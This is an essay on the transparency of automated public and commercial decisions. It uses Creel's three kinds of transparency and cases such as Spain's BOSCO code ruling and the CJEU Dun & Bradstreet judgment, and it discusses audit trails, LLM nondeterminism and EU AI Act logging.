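Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) recounts how Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the code after noticing errors in the program's results. In September 2018, it requested the code, the technical specification and the results of the ministry's tests. Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. The ministry handed over one document explaining what the program does and how, and another listing applicants' possible situations and the program's response to each. Civio told the courts that BOSCO had wrongly refused the subsidy to widows and had demanded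 a consent from large families that the regulations do not require.

The court of first instance thought the two documents were enough to show how the program worked and whether it worked correctly, and both it and a second court refused access to the code. The government's lawyers added that applicants who disagree with a refusal can show that they meet the legal requirements, which are public. This is reasonable for someone who already suspects a mistake and knows the regulations well. But an applicant who gets no reasons can't tell which requirement the program treated as unmet, and many people who should have received the subsidy will assume that the computer was right. The Tribunal Supremo also noted that an automated program repeats its errors for everyone in the same position.

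On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It held that a functional explanation from the administration did not guarantee enough transparency, because without access to the code nobody could check "with exactness and detail" that the program's instructions followed the law. The judgment defines source code as the translation of an algorithm into a programming language, which is close to Creel's distinction between functional and structural transparency. In several places it uses "algorithm or source code" as if they were the same thing, but its central argument depends on the difference. The ministry's documents described the rule BOSCO was meant to follow, and the dispute was about whether the code followed it.

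The government had also argued that publishing the code would help attackers find weaknesses and reach the databases behind it, which hold details such as disability and whether an applicant is a victim of gender violence. The court accepted this risk but observed that it exists for any program, so refusing access on this ground alone would leave no right to see code. It added that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early enough to repair them, and pointed out that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. On intellectual property, the state had written BOSCO itself for a public purpose and was not trying to make money from it. The court suggested that conditions on use, such as a signed promise of confidentiality, could reduce the remaining risk.

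Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as extending transparency to every public algorithm that affects people's rights. That is fair for transparency in general, but the court was more cautious about source code, writing that transparency may "on occasion" require access to it. The court gave weight to the facts that BOSCO decides automatically about a social right, gives no reasons for refusals, and has no independent authority supervising it. An agency whose program only advises a caseworker, and explains its advice, could argue that its case is different.

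The two errors that Civio described had been found without the code. With the code, a reviewer could look for their cause and for other errors, for instance by checking whether the program has a branch for widows and what that branch does. In case its main request failed, Civio had also asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Accepting this narrower request would have been risky. In the benefit program, such an extract would contain the addition and the threshold, which are both correct, but omit the date calculation and the removal of duplicates.

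Even the complete code would not show whether an electricity company mistyped an income or a tax database held an old address. Civio had asked for the version in use in 2018, and the program may well have changed since, so a reviewer may not be reading the code used to refuse a particular household. In August 2026, Vink reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests based on the judgment, with the algorithms of the social security and public employment services among its priorities.

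### Italy's teachers and France's students

An Italian court had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In 2016 Italy's education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts across the country, and a teachers' union asked to see the code. The ministry instead supplied a description in ordinary Italian. In 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio ordered it to release the code as well, because the description was not an adequate substitute. Two years later, in another dispute over teachers' posts, Italy's Council of State required the technical formula to come with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule. Most teachers needed such an explanation to use the code, but they could check the explanation only if they also had the code.

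Disclosure went further in France, but it left out how universities ranked applicants, which many applicants cared about. Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, opened in 2018, and the government published the source code for its central procedure that year. Programmers could see how the platform combined each university's ranking of applicants with quotas, for example for students on grants, and how it sent out offers. But the universities produced those rankings themselves, some with their own software, which the published code did not include. In 2019 France's highest administrative court refused a student union access to one university's software. The Constitutional Council ruled the next year that, once admissions were over, each institution must publish the criteria it had used and say how far it had relied on an algorithm. From the central code alone, a rejected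 applicant could confirm that the platform had handled the ranking correctly, but not learn why the university had placed other applicants higher.

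## Run transparency, or knowing what happened in a particular case

A claimant with an earlier overpayment and a late income report got 2 points instead of 5 because the file of last year's records failed to load the night the program ran. Someone could know the benefit office's table and have read every line of its program without being able to explain that score. Explaining it takes run transparency, which, according to Creel, requires examining a particular run together with its hardware and input data. Creel expects this to reveal faults that appear only when a program runs on particular hardware, receives data its programmers did not expect, or passes through the layers of software that turn it into machine code.

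### Flipped bits

Creel's example of a hardware fault comes from telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere to measure faint radiation left over from the early universe. Powerful cosmic rays can flip bits, the 0s and 1s in which a telescope's computer stores data, and corrupt its measurements. The scientists therefore use circuits that are less sensitive to cosmic rays and can detect and repair the flips that still occur. Nobody could trace such an error from the algorithm or the code, because both are correct.

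A flipped bit could also change a benefit decision. In binary, a score of 4 is 100 and a score of 5 is 101, so flipping the last bit would send a 4-point claim to review. If the office ran the claim again, it would almost certainly get 4. It would notice the fault only if it had kept the first score.

Something similar probably happened in 2003 in the Belgian municipality of Schaerbeek, where an electronic voting system gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. A single flipped bit can add exactly that number (2^12). Officials noticed the error because the total was impossibly high, and a second count of the stored votes gave the right number. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. In most offices, though, a missing file is a much more likely problem than a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

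### Skewed arrest records

Creel also gives an example of a fault in the input data. Some American courts use risk scores such as COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and many of these scores rely on the number of earlier arrests. That number is a biased measure of what people have done if the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes. Suppose two defendants have each committed eight thefts, and the police arrested the first for two of them and the second for four. The second defendant would get a worse score for the same conduct.

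Creel argues that nobody can identify this fault from the algorithm or the code without also knowing how the police collected the data, how the data are distributed and how the software uses them. This is right, but a record of the second defendant's run wouldn't reveal the fault either. It would show four arrests, all of which took place, and a program that counted them correctly. Finding the skew requires comparing arrests with offences across many people, and the information about offences is not in the computer. A person who knew that the rule counts arrests, and knew how the police patrol, could suspect the problem before the program had scored anyone.

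So the example fits the definition only if "input data" includes the history of the data. Including it is reasonable because an input's origin affects how much people should trust it. But learning that history takes different evidence from learning what went into a particular run. The benefit office could discover that a file was missing from the record of a single night, whereas skewed arrest data affect thousands of runs in the same way and look normal in each.

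Arrest records can also affect a score earlier, when the model is trained. If a learning algorithm derived the weights from past cases in which a new arrest was the only available sign of reoffending, the model learned to predict arrests. Its weights may then disadvantage even a defendant with no earlier arrests, for instance because of the neighbourhood they live in.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

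Creel makes the harder claim that DeepDream, a Google tool for visualising what an image-recognition network responds to, increased run transparency. The researchers started from an image of random noise, made two random changes to it, and had the network pick which version was closer to "dumbbell". They repeated this many times. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps of people lifting them. The researchers concluded that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. Creel counts this as run transparency because the pictures gave the team access to features of the training data that they hadn't known about.

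Suppose the network labels a photograph of a bare forearm "dumbbell". The input to that run was the photograph, not the training pictures, since the network had finished learning long before. DeepDream's images would be the same if nobody had submitted the photograph, so we can't learn from them what happened to it. They do help to explain the mistake, because they show that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell". But this is a fact about the learned rule, and Creel's description of the benefit, a "high-level understanding of which features the algorithm is using", sounds like partial functional transparency.

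Creel's claim is easier to defend if the run in question is the training run. Training a network means running a program, the learning algorithm, with the labelled pictures as input. The arms are only a clue about that input, because a training set in which most, but not all, dumbbells came with arms might have led to similar images. Engineers could find out directly by counting the dumbbells with and without arms in the training set. As Creel points out, though, they were unlikely to have thought of this from the network's correct answers alone.

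It therefore helps to say which run one means. A record of the training run can help explain why the benefit office's model gives 3 points for an earlier overpayment. A claimant who wants to know why the program found no overpayment needs a record of the run that scored the claim.

### What an audit trail has to hold

An audit trail is a stored record of the inputs, system version, steps and outputs for each decision. Canada's impact assessment includes questions about audit trails. The most demanding use of an audit trail is replay, in which an auditor feeds the stored inputs into the same version of the system, with the same settings, and compares the new output with the old one. The benefit office would need to store at least the following:

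| Item in the record | What the office could find out with it |
|---|---|
| Value of each input | Whether the program treated "earlier overpayment" as yes or no |
| Source of each input, and whether it loaded | Whether "no" meant no overpayment or a missing file |
| Version of the table and program | Which points and which code applied on that day |
| Settings, such as the threshold | Whether a claim with 4 points went to review because someone had lowered the threshold |
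| Random seed | Whether chance picked the claim for a spot check |
| Points for each line of the table | Where a rerun starts to differ from the original |
| Score and decision | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Changes by staff, with name, time and reason | Whether a person overrode the program |

Suppose the office also reviews one low-scoring claim in a hundred, chosen at random, to see what the score misses. Computers usually produce random-looking numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. With the seed and the claim's place in the queue, an auditor can check that a claimant with 0 points was picked by chance. The office would have to fix the seed before the claims arrive, because otherwise an employee could try seeds until one picked a particular person.

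Practical guides recommend a similar record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* lists input and output data, timestamps, expected outputs and changes made by users. The source of each input is easy to overlook, but omitting it can make a faulty decision look sound. If the benefit office had stored only the five yes-or-no answers, rerunning the claim that had a missing file would give 2 points again. Because the fault occurred before the program received the answers, the rerun would not reveal it and would seem to confirm the decision.

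Fetching the data again would avoid this. The file would now load, the program would find the overpayment and the score would be 5. But records change, and an auditor who fetches a claimant's address two years later may get a different one. The office therefore has to keep a copy of the records as they were on the day of the run, or be able to restore them. Each copy adds to the personal data the office must protect.

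A successful replay shows that the stored inputs, program and settings are enough to produce the result, not that the result is correct. The program that counted a move 23 months ago as recent would make the same mistake in every rerun. A failed replay is more informative, because it means that something outside the record affected the output. The cause could be a flipped bit, an update to a ready-made function, or an employee's unlogged change.

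### When a person takes part in the decision

Nobody can rerun a meeting the way software can repeat a calculation. Brännström and colleagues found this difficulty when they studied recruitment at a municipality that was considering an AI tool but had not yet adopted it. Recruiters and hiring managers gave each candidate one of four grades, with no structured requirement to document why, and then met to choose a shortlist without formally recording their reasons. A rejected candidate could appeal, but whoever heard the appeal would have had to rely on what the participants remembered.

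Brännström and colleagues distinguish questions about how a process works from questions about a specific run of it. Their list for a person who assesses appeals includes four questions:

- What was the decision based on?
- Does the appellant's account match what happened?
- Did the staff follow the procedure as designed?
- Would the decision have been different if the facts the appellant raises are true?

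Good logs can settle the first three. For the last one, the assessor also needs a working copy of the system, or at least of the relevant part, where they can change an answer and see what happens.

The AI tool itself had a gap of this kind. It interviewed candidates by chat. Software scored most of the answers, and human evaluators scored the rest. The documentation described how the system chose between the two, but the results sent to the municipality did not indicate which had been used for a given candidate. Recruiters would see a score for each question, and candidates would see only their total. A candidate could therefore know how the system chose and still not know whether a person or a program had scored their answers. Adding a field to the output that records this would fix the problem.

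### Different answers to the same question

Replay assumes that a program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but the large language models behind chatbots often give different outputs. Such a model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory identical requests should produce identical texts.

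*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test of that theory. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

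The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in these models with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and each later token depends on the ones before it.

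Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions varied with the number of other users. To save time, a server processes requests from several people together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The text that one person receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes from one user's request to another's. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because graphics chips do many calculations in parallel, and some parts of the chip happen to finish sooner than others. But when Thinking Machines repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was exactly the same every time.

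The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten calculations made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42, although the researchers had not put much effort into speed. Changing the chip or software version can still alter the results, so both belong in the audit trail.

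Suppose the benefit office uses a language model to read claimants' letters and report whether they gave a good reason for reporting income late. An auditor who repeated a request under the conditions of the Feynman test would have less than an 8% chance of getting exactly the same text, because no single text made up more than 7.8% of the outputs. That figure exaggerates the problem, since the office needs only a yes or a no and many of the 80 texts may have differed only in wording. The experiment did not measure how often a decision would change. The risk is probably greatest for borderline letters, where the model gives the two answers nearly equal probabilities, and people are also likely to dispute those cases.

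In principle, the office could replay the original run by storing the whole batch, because the server gives the same outputs for an identical batch of requests. But the batch might include letters from other claimants or, on a commercial server, requests from strangers. It is easier to store the model's original answer, which also lets the claimant see what the office relied on. The auditor could also repeat the request many times. If 40% of the reruns gave the opposite answer, the office would have a good reason to let a person decide.

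### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). These include many systems used in recruitment, credit and public benefits, for which the duty starts to apply in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

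Article 12 does not specify what most logs must contain. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, they must help identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisations that use it monitor its operation. These purposes all concern the system's overall behaviour, so a provider might satisfy them with logs of error rates and unusual events that would not let anyone reconstruct a particular decision.

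*Article 12 record keeping* sets minimum log contents for only one group of systems, those used for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. This would help someone the police had stopped because of a false match. But the list leaves out the software version and the threshold for a match, and it covers only inputs that produced a match, so it would be little help to an auditor who wanted to know why the system had missed a wanted person.

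An organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. If the benefit office deleted its logs after six months, a claimant who discovered a mistake a year later could no longer find out how it had happened.

### A mobile phone contract in Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a more direct right. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This could mean the general rule or its application to one person. *Right to explanation*, an analysis of how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, describes an argument that an abstract account of the mechanism would always be enough, because the GDPR uses the same words for the information that organisations must give people beforehand, when there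 is no decision to explain.

The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce this decision, asked the Court of Justice what exactly the firm had to do.

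The enforcing court, in Vienna, had a detailed list in mind. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary by Swiss specialists in banking law, it thought that CK should receive at least:

- the data that the firm had processed
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the formula had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

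It also wanted the firm to list the scores given to other people under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. The formula and the intervals describe the rule, and CK's data and values describe the run. The other people's scores could have helped CK see whether the firm had treated similar customers alike.

According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can tell which of their personal data it used, and how. The word "actually" excludes a purely abstract account. A leaflet on how credit scoring works in general would not have told CK why a good score had led to a refusal.

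### Why a formula was not enough

The court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF adds that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. People have a right to an explanation so that they can give their view of a decision and challenge it, and a formula they can't follow doesn't help them do either. The apartment-price experiments support this concern, because participants struggled to use even eight visible weights.

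Even a readable formula would leave out the facts of the case. Suppose the benefit office confuses two claimants with the same name and records that one of them has moved house. She already had 3 points for an earlier overpayment, so the error raises her score to 5 and sends her claim to review. The published table shows that a change of address adds 2 points, but she hasn't moved, so she has no reason to suspect that this affected her score. If the office told her that it had recorded a change of address in March, she could correct the mistake at once.

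The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The office could tell this claimant that it would have paid her without review if she had not moved. Such a statement is short and requires no mathematics, but its usefulness depends on which change the office mentions. The office could equally truthfully tell her that she would have had 2 points without the earlier overpayment, and she would never learn about the wrong address. The duty to explain which data it used is therefore at least as important as the suggestion about changes.

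*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) describes a stricter standard, in which a right to explanation is the right to know all the relevant factors and the specific form each took in the case. For the benefit score, that is a list of five lines. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, a complete list would conflict with the court's demand for a concise explanation, so somebody would have to choose what to leave out.

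Seven months later, in its judgment on Spain's BOSCO program, the Tribunal Supremo held that an explanation was not enough without the code. The two rulings are compatible because the people asking needed different things. Civio wanted to check whether a public program followed the law for every applicant, including widows, which requires the code. CK wanted to know what a firm had done with one person's data, and the code alone would not have shown which data the firm had entered.

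Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU held that a firm raising this objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the outcome of CK's dispute to the Austrian court.

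The judgment did not order anyone to keep an audit trail, but a firm can hardly describe the procedure it actually applied without a record of it. If Dun & Bradstreet had since updated its model and overwritten CK's data, it could only have described how the new model would treat CK's new data.

### Explanations when a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right applies only if the decision, or at least its decisive stage, is fully automated. In the earlier *Schufa* case, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit-scoring firm can itself be making an automated decision when it produces a score. If an employee at the benefit office considers the score along with other evidence before rejecting a claim, the claimant may not have this right.

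Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR usually takes precedence.

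The text doesn't define "meaningful". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful to someone when it answers the questions they have a right to ask. The municipality would have had trouble meeting either standard with the recruitment tool in their study. A rejected candidate could ask what role the AI system had played, and the municipality could not have told from the results whether the system had scored that candidate's answers or passed them to a human evaluator.

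## Whether the three kinds are independent, and what they leave out

A job candidate could learn part of the rule from the recruitment tool's documentation and still know very little about their own run. Creel claims more generally that each of the three kinds of transparency can exist without the other two. If so, an office that publishes one kind of information can't assume it has supplied the others.

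### Creel's argument

The argument rests on four premises:

- Many different programs can carry out one algorithm, so a person can know the algorithm without knowing the parts of the program.
- Almost any program breaks down easily into steps, so a person can follow the steps without learning what rule they add up to.
- Some faults come from the hardware or the data, so a person can know the rule and the code and still not know what happened in a run.
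- The tools that computer scientists have built to reduce opacity each increase only one kind of transparency.

Creel directs the premise about steps against Humphreys, who expected that understanding a model's steps would also mean understanding its algorithm. Creel argues that someone can understand the steps without understanding the algorithm.

Creel supports the premise about tools with two examples. One is DeepDream, which is a doubtful case of run transparency because its pictures mostly revealed something about the learned rule. The other is LIME, a program that explains single predictions of a complex model by fitting a much simpler model to its behaviour on similar cases. If a system diagnoses flu, LIME might report that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Creel calls this functional transparency about one decision,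 and it requires no knowledge of code or hardware. But Creel concedes that the diagnostic system never builds the simple model that LIME presents. The doctor learns roughly what would change the diagnosis for similar patients, but not the full rule the system follows.

Creel concludes that having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having any other. This is weaker than saying that each kind can exist alone. If three sisters always visit their mother in pairs, no sister's presence guarantees that of any other particular sister, yet none comes alone. To test the stronger claim, we have to check every combination of the three kinds.

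| Knows the rule | Knows the code | Knows the run | Who at the benefit office could be in this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A claimant who hears only that a computer picked the claim |
| Yes | No | No | A claimant who has read the complete table |
| No | No | Yes | A clerk who has the log of one claim, but neither the table nor the code |
| Yes | Yes | No | A programmer who has no record of the night the file failed to load |
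| Yes | No | Yes | An auditor who has the table and the log but can't read code |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An auditor who has all three and time to study them |
| No | Yes | No | Probably nobody |
| No | Yes | Yes | Probably nobody |

The clerk's log might show that last year's records did not load, that the program therefore found no overpayment, and that the office paid the claim. The clerk knows what happened, but can't tell that the missing records changed the score without knowing that an overpayment carries points. Even when the kinds of knowledge are separate, finding a fault usually requires comparing two of them. They can also become less separate over time. If the log lists the points for each line, a clerk who reads a handful of logs can reconstruct most of the table.

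The last two rows are harder to fill. A programmer who understood how the benefit program turns every possible claim into a score could write the table down.

### Whether knowing the code requires knowing the rule

Creel describes structural transparency in one passage as knowledge of how an algorithm is realised in code, and in another as an understanding of "how the code as written brings about the result of the program". Only the first description mentions an algorithm.

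On the stronger reading, a person has structural transparency only if they know how the code carries out a particular rule, which requires knowing the rule. Structural transparency therefore requires functional transparency, and the last two rows of the table are impossible for any system. The other six combinations remain possible. For example, a person can know the rule without knowing the code, or know both without knowing the run.

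On the weaker reading, it is enough to understand how the parts of the code together produce the output, even if one cannot state the rule. All eight combinations are then possible, though not for every system. An engineer may understand the short program that runs a neural network but be unable to say what policy the network follows. The last two rows stay empty for the benefit score even on this reading, because its rule is so short that anyone who understands the code can extract it.

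Creel seems to need both readings. Creel argues against Lipton and Humphreys that tracing steps is not enough and that one must know how the parts of the program support the algorithm, which is the stronger reading. But to show that structural transparency can exist without functional transparency, Creel relies on the same shallow division into steps, calling it "a partial form of structural transparency". This shows that partial knowledge of the code need not reveal the rule, but leaves open whether full knowledge could also fail to reveal it.

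Creel could reply that "algorithm" applies at more than one level. A neural network's code carries out a low-level procedure of multiplying, adding and passing on the results. An engineer can know exactly how the code does this and still lack the high-level rule that functional transparency requires. This reply works for networks, but it means anyone who claims structural transparency has to say which description of the algorithm they mean. It also doesn't work for the benefit score, whose low-level and high-level descriptions are nearly the same.

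So the kinds are independent, but not equally in both directions, and the degree depends on the size of the system. For a program like Spain's BOSCO, which applies written eligibility rules, a skilled reader could probably work out the rule from the complete code, but nobody could reconstruct the code from the ministry's description of the rule. If only one of the two is available, the code is therefore more useful to request. This does not hold for a large learned model, because even an expert may be unable to state the rule from its code and weights.

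### Two programs and two runs

A system that learns has one program for training and another for use, each with its own algorithm, code and runs. Asking about each kind of transparency for each program, as Creel encourages in a footnote, gives six questions.

| Kind | About training | About use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | By what procedure did the office derive the points from old claims? | What points and threshold does the office apply? |
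| Structural | How does the training code carry out that procedure? | How does the scoring code apply the points? |
| Run | What happened when the office trained this model? | What happened when the program scored this claim? |

The questions about training are easy to neglect because claimants never deal with the training program. Suppose its code treats every unreviewed old claim as sound. The learning procedure is correct as specified, and the scoring code applies the resulting points correctly. But if the office has rarely reviewed people with two employers, the training data will contain few known wrong payments to them, and the model will probably give too few points for having two employers.

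The training run can also determine the rule when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the office trains a perceptron on two old claims that were both wrong payments. Claim A had an earlier overpayment and a late income report. Claim B had a late income report and a missing document. Each feature starts at 0 points, and the model flags any claim whose features total at least 1 point. Whenever the model fails to flag a wrong payment, the training program adds 1 point to each of that claim's features.

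If the program takes claim A first, the total is 0, so it gives 1 point each to earlier overpayments and late reports. Claim B then scores 1 for its late report, which is enough to flag it, so the points don't change. If the program takes claim B first, it gives 1 point each to late reports and missing documents. Claim A then scores 1 for its late report, so earlier overpayments stay at 0 points. Both models flag both old claims. But a new claimant whose only feature is an earlier overpayment goes to review under the first model and gets paid under the second. The procedure, code and data are identical in both cases, so only a record of the order in which the program took the claims can explain why this claimant has to wait.

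The number of questions is not always six. If the staff chose the points by hand, there was no training and three questions are enough. The recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied uses fine-tuned language models, which are trained on general text and then trained again for a narrower task. These models have at least two training runs, often at different companies, and the company that did the second may know little about the first. A system that keeps learning while in use has a new rule after every update, so anyone asking about its rule has to specify a date.

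### Trusting a system without looking inside

Even complete answers to all six questions would not show that a system's outputs are correct. For the philosopher Juan Durán, this is a reason to look for trust elsewhere. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, proposes computational reliabilism, according to which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that tends to give true outputs most of the time. The evidence for this comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, of three types:

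- technical performance, such as low error rates and tests against independent data
- the use of established scientific knowledge and expertise in building the algorithm
- scrutiny by the relevant community, for instance through debate and attempts to replicate results

Durán compares this with a microscope, which people trust because it is built using the laws of optics, its users are trained, and a community can reject bad observations.

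Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that we can't use transparency to decide whether to believe the label "criminal", because an account of how the network got from the shape of a mouth to that label only cites the functions whose output is in doubt. Under reliabilism, we clearly should not believe it, because nothing in the network connects with what psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

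This is a good argument against treating an account of the mechanism as proof that its results are true. But Creel wants transparency partly to find faults, and it might well have helped here. A critic who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth could ask whether people in the convicts' photographs simply smiled less. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could make a similar objection by showing that the network ignores the scientifically relevant features.

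Several of Durán's indicators, including the treatment of kludges and the formal verification of code, also require somebody to look inside the system, because nobody can assess them from results alone. A person who relies on these indicators can do without structural transparency because an engineer has it. This division of labour is often sensible, but it makes the engineer's access part of the grounds for trust.

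The benefit office could test reliability by investigating some of the claims it would otherwise pay. If it checked 1,000 at random and found 990 sound, it would have a good reason to pay the next low-scoring claim, even if nobody there knew the points. But the average would not reveal whether all 10 bad payments dated from the night the file failed to load. A good average also doesn't help a claimant who is waiting for a review because of a wrong address.

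A system that is reliable in one place may also be unreliable in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in American hospitals. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or came close to, the judgement of local doctors. An office that bought its score from another city would need new evidence that the score is reliable locally. Durán admits that the theory does not yet include a way to weigh conflicting indicators, which is a serious gap for an office with low error rates but many complaints.

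### Goals and patterns across many decisions

Creel's scheme does not cover why an office scores claims at all. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) make such reasons central in *Transparency as design publicity*, arguing that the public should know what an algorithm is for, how its designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well it achieves the goal. They call these value, translation and performance transparency.

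The benefit office values preventing wrong payments, but how to translate that value into something a score can predict is less obvious. No database records which past payments were truly wrong, so the office might count every case in which it later demanded money back as a wrong payment. That would include people who owed nothing and paid because they didn't dare to object. Somebody could know the learned points, the code and every run without noticing that the score predicts demands for repayment rather than wrong payments.

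Loi and colleagues' best argument is that an explanation of a single decision does not justify the features it cites. If the office tells a claimant that it would have paid without the change of address, the claimant learns what to correct or avoid, but not why moving house should count against anyone. Such an explanation may also hide discrimination. A score that uses postcodes can disadvantage an ethnic group although ethnicity is not among its inputs, and no explanation of one decision would mention it. An explanation can also wrongly suggest unfairness. It might show that a bank would have made a different decision about a loan if the applicant had been of another race, but the designers may have included race to even out the model's errors between groups.

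The properties that matter most here appear only over many decisions. Creel's run transparency covers one run at a time, so a person could inspect any number of flawless records of single runs without asking how errors are distributed. The skew in the arrest records behind some American risk scores is a similar case.

Loi and colleagues go further and argue that if an algorithm pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the organisation uses it consistently, then all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They draw on John Rawls's idea that a fair procedure can make its outcome fair. This is plausible for the benefit office as long as a wrong prediction only means a short wait for a review. But consistent use depends on the code and the runs. An office could publish its goal, its measure and its test results while a forgotten line of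 code subtracts 2 points in one postcode. Loi and colleagues offer design publicity only to let the public judge a system from an impartial standpoint, and don't claim that it meets every need. A claimant who wants to know what went wrong with one claim needs other information.

### Transparent to whom

The table of combinations describes what a particular person knows, while lawmakers usually speak of transparent systems. Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity always depends on somebody's situation. Greif starts from Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. Whether software is opaque therefore doesn't depend on the software alone, because people differ in what they know and in what they regard as relevant.

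This has the awkward consequence that the score remains opaque to each claimant until they read the benefit office's table, even if the office pins it to the waiting room wall. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, therefore prefer the philosopher Claus Beisbart's view that something is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know. Difficulty depends on both the system and the reader, since a million weights are hard for anyone to understand, while small print is hard only for some people to read. Creel's definition fits this view fairly well because it depends on whether skilled people could know the rule, not whether anyone does.

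Hayes and colleagues conclude that transparency is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose. The kind of knowledge needed depends largely on the purpose. Muralidharan and Savulescu list several ends that people expect transparency to serve, including treating similar cases alike, challenging decisions, and planning ahead to avoid bad ones. A claimant who wants to plan needs to know the rule before applying. A claimant who wants to challenge a decision needs the record of the run that produced it. Checking that an office treats similar cases alike requires the records of many runs.

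Greif also distinguishes opacity due to complexity, which better methods might reduce, from opacity due to what Greif calls universality. Computers model storms, proteins and benefit claims with the same elementary operations, so the operations themselves don't show what they stand for. Greif compares them to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing individually, whereas a single brush stroke in a painting may represent an object.

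The difficulty can arise even in a five-line score. A stored 1 might mean a missing document or a second employer, and a reader can tell which only from the documentation. The label "income reported late" also doesn't show whether a report counts from the day the claimant posts it or the day the office opens it. Somebody could know the formula, the code and the run and still be mistaken about what the score measures. Creel's functional transparency rules out this mistake only if knowing the rule includes knowing what its inputs represent, and it seems best to include that knowledge.

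### Seeing and governing

A claimant may know that the office has the wrong address but have no form for correcting it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the tendency to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and argue that it is inadequate for governing algorithmic systems.

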